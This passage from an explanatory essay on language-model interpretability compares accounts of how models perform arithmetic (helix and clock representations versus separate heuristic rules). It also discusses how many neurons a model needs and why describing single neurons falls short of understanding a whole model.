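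In GPT-J, the simplest of the three models, the researchers then kept 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and replaced each one's input with a formula made of waves in a, b and a + b. This preserved about 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave. The clock rule can be stated in one sentence, but the formula has 27 adjustable numbers for each neuron, or about 124,000 in all. That is far fewer than the roughly 19 million weights it replaces, but more than twelve for each of the 10,000 sums. Even with this formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the model combines two helices into one.

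| | Separate rules | Helix and clock |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Four operations, with numbers up to 1,000 in Llama | Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, plus five other tasks |
| What should happen | Deleting a rule's neurons harms the problems it covers | Moving a number along the helix changes the answer to match |
| Precision of the description | Not measured | About 75% in GPT-J |
| Main gap | How strongly each rule should count | How the helix for a + b arises |

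Nikankin and colleagues report that the model keeps 96% of its performance when they replace every component except the important ones with its average value. The important components still used their real activations, so this figure shows which components matter but doesn't test whether the rules describe them. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran their formula in place of the real values, which is a harder test, so the 96% can't be compared directly with the 75%.

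The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave with a period of 10 that peaks at sums ending in 6. The wave is 1 for those sums, 0.81 for sums ending in 5 or 7, and 0.31 for sums ending in 4 or 8. If the neuron responds only above 0.7, a researcher who looks at single neurons will record the rule "the sum ends in 5, 6 or 7". A researcher who looks at the whole layer will see a circle with period 10. Similarly, part of a wave with a long period looks like a rule about a range of numbers.

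Later work supports this reading for one model. Feucht and colleagues found 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that fall into separate clusters, and each cluster computes the sum for one period. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours, so the description in waves covers more tasks than its discoverers tested. The description also explains an error. When Feucht and colleagues moved the model's result for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model's answer was often 14, as they expected, but sometimes 114. Numbers that differ by 100 occupy the same point on every circle whose period divides 100. They suggest the model never needed to represent the hundreds for months, because those sums are always small.

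*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that different language models learn similar periodic representations of numbers. The periods may still differ in models that split numbers in other ways. When a number is split into several three-digit tokens, the model has to compute each token of a sum modulo 1,000, which favours circular representations. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into single digits, so it must also have a way to combine them.

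Researchers still disagree about whether the rules amount to an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models have a single coherent algorithm, partly because the models make mistakes that a proper algorithm would not. A shortage of rules does not explain the wrong answers. On average, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock may be one of several methods working together, and found that it matters less in Llama than in the other two models.

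Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, think such mixtures are typical of language models. They argue that a model's answer usually comes from many mechanisms of uneven reliability, which can duplicate one another or drown one another out, and that more than one combination may be enough for a task. This would explain why deleting one rule leaves most answers intact. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that a combination of rough rules predicted models' behaviour better than the alternatives it tested, though exact calculation may exist alongside the rules. If so, an account of the exact calculation alone could describe that mechanism accurately and still predict the model's answers imperfectly. A more precise account would have to include the rough rules too.

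### How many neurons a model needs

Arithmetic is a tiny part of what a language model does. Tigges and colleagues looked for a description that covers all kinds of text. They studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. The neurons in each layer are divided into groups called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few experts for each token. They kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or about 7.8%, and set the others to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

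They also found that most neurons have either one role or one that matters far more than the others, though they accept that some have several unrelated roles. The written descriptions predict a neuron's activation most precisely when it is among the neuron's top or bottom 3%, which is also when the neuron has most of its influence.

Even a 2.9% rise in loss adds up over a long passage. If the original loss is 2, the rise is 0.058, and the model typically gives each correct token about 6% less probability. Over 100 tokens, these reductions multiply and lower the probability of the whole passage by a factor of about 330. That is too large to ignore for someone who wants to rule out a rare sequence of actions.

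The share also depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues left untouched a further expert that works on every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, according to inneratom-ai. If one ranks all the active neurons together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

The same author measured Gemma 3 as part of a study of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. In all four families of ordinary, single-group models, including Gemma 3, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the number needed rose about twentyfold while the total grew 36-fold, so the share fell by less than half. The number needed rose about sixfold in Qwen3, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite. The families cover different ranges of sizes, so these figures don't show that Granite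 models are easier to read.

The study also gives a reason to be careful with mixture-of-experts models. Their neurons look unusually selective because their strongest activations occur on only a few distinct tokens. But in two of these models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering program sorted the tokens instead of the router. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore came from grouping similar text before looking at the neurons. The author has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

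### Why most neurons can be describable and most of a model unknown

Jacob Hilton estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models, a figure *Media Monitor* (2026) also reported. This need not conflict with Cammarata's view that most neurons have one main job, because the two claims are about different things.

A description of a neuron covers when it is active and what it contributes, but not why the model's combination of neurons produces one answer rather than another. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on each token, which form about 41 billion pairs. Most of those pairs probably don't interact in any important way, but someone has to find the ones that do.

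The standards of precision differ as well. The simulations by Tigges and colleagues repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. At the Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, the standard is to calculate a network's error rate from its weights. The largest network the researchers there think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, 0.01% would be 800,000 weights, so Hilton's "less than 0.01%" may even be generous. The news reports don't include his method for arriving at the figure, which is best read as a judgement about how far the field has to go.

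Nobody has shown that researchers can replace a whole model with descriptions of its neurons, and the claims would conflict if one side said this was already possible. A direct test would be to simulate a few neurons at once from their descriptions, then add more and record how fast the loss rises. If the errors mostly cancelled, as they do in the small adding network, the descriptions would be worth much more than Hilton's estimate suggests. If the errors built up, the descriptions would help researchers find out what a neuron does but would not together explain the model.

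### Which conflicts are likely to last

The ratings in the table are rough. Those for intuitiveness are the least certain, because none of these studies timed human readers.

| Description | Precision | Generality | Intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock picture of modular addition | Medium: predicts near-ties but omits how the neurons work | Medium: many small networks, one task | High |
| Numerical integration | High: errors of 3–5%, with a much looser guarantee | Low: one layer in one design | Low without calculus |
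| Separate rules for arithmetic | Unknown: nobody ran the rules in place of the neurons | Medium: four operations in four models | High for one rule, low for thousands |
| Helix and clock in language models | Medium: about 75% in GPT-J | Medium: three models, less accurate for some tasks | High as a picture, low as 124,000 numbers |
| Descriptions of single neurons | Medium: 73% of repairable damage, for strong activations | High across texts, but tested on one model | High for one neuron, low for a whole model |

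No description rates high in all three columns. One reason, which better research won't remove, is that noise and memorised examples have no short general description. An account that reproduces them has to list them, and the list will be long and apply to little else. At that end of Vaintrob's scale, anyone who wants more precision has to give up some generality and intuitiveness. Readers can avoid this trade-off only by deciding that they don't need those details, and they might eventually be able to use the physicists' approach to work out when that is safe.

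Other conflicts in the table look like unfinished work. The clock picture seemed to sacrifice completeness for intuitiveness until Yip and colleagues found the missing step. Their guarantee is loose for a known reason, and a better way to count overlapping rectangles might tighten it. No one has given the rules and the helix the same test on the same problems. Researchers could turn each rule into a number for how strongly the neuron should respond, run the rules in place of the neurons, and compare the result with the 75% for waves. They could also check whether the rules need more or fewer adjustable numbers to do as well.

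It is harder to say whether large models will always need too many parts for a reader to follow. The number of neurons per token grows with model size, but neurons may not be the right parts to count. In Llama, 28 neurons reduce to a few clusters, one for each period, and a reader who knows about the circles doesn't need to remember each neuron. Someone could repeat the study of 23 models, counting such clusters instead of neurons, to see whether the number per token still rises. If it does, readers who want to follow a whole model will have to accept a coarser description as models grow.
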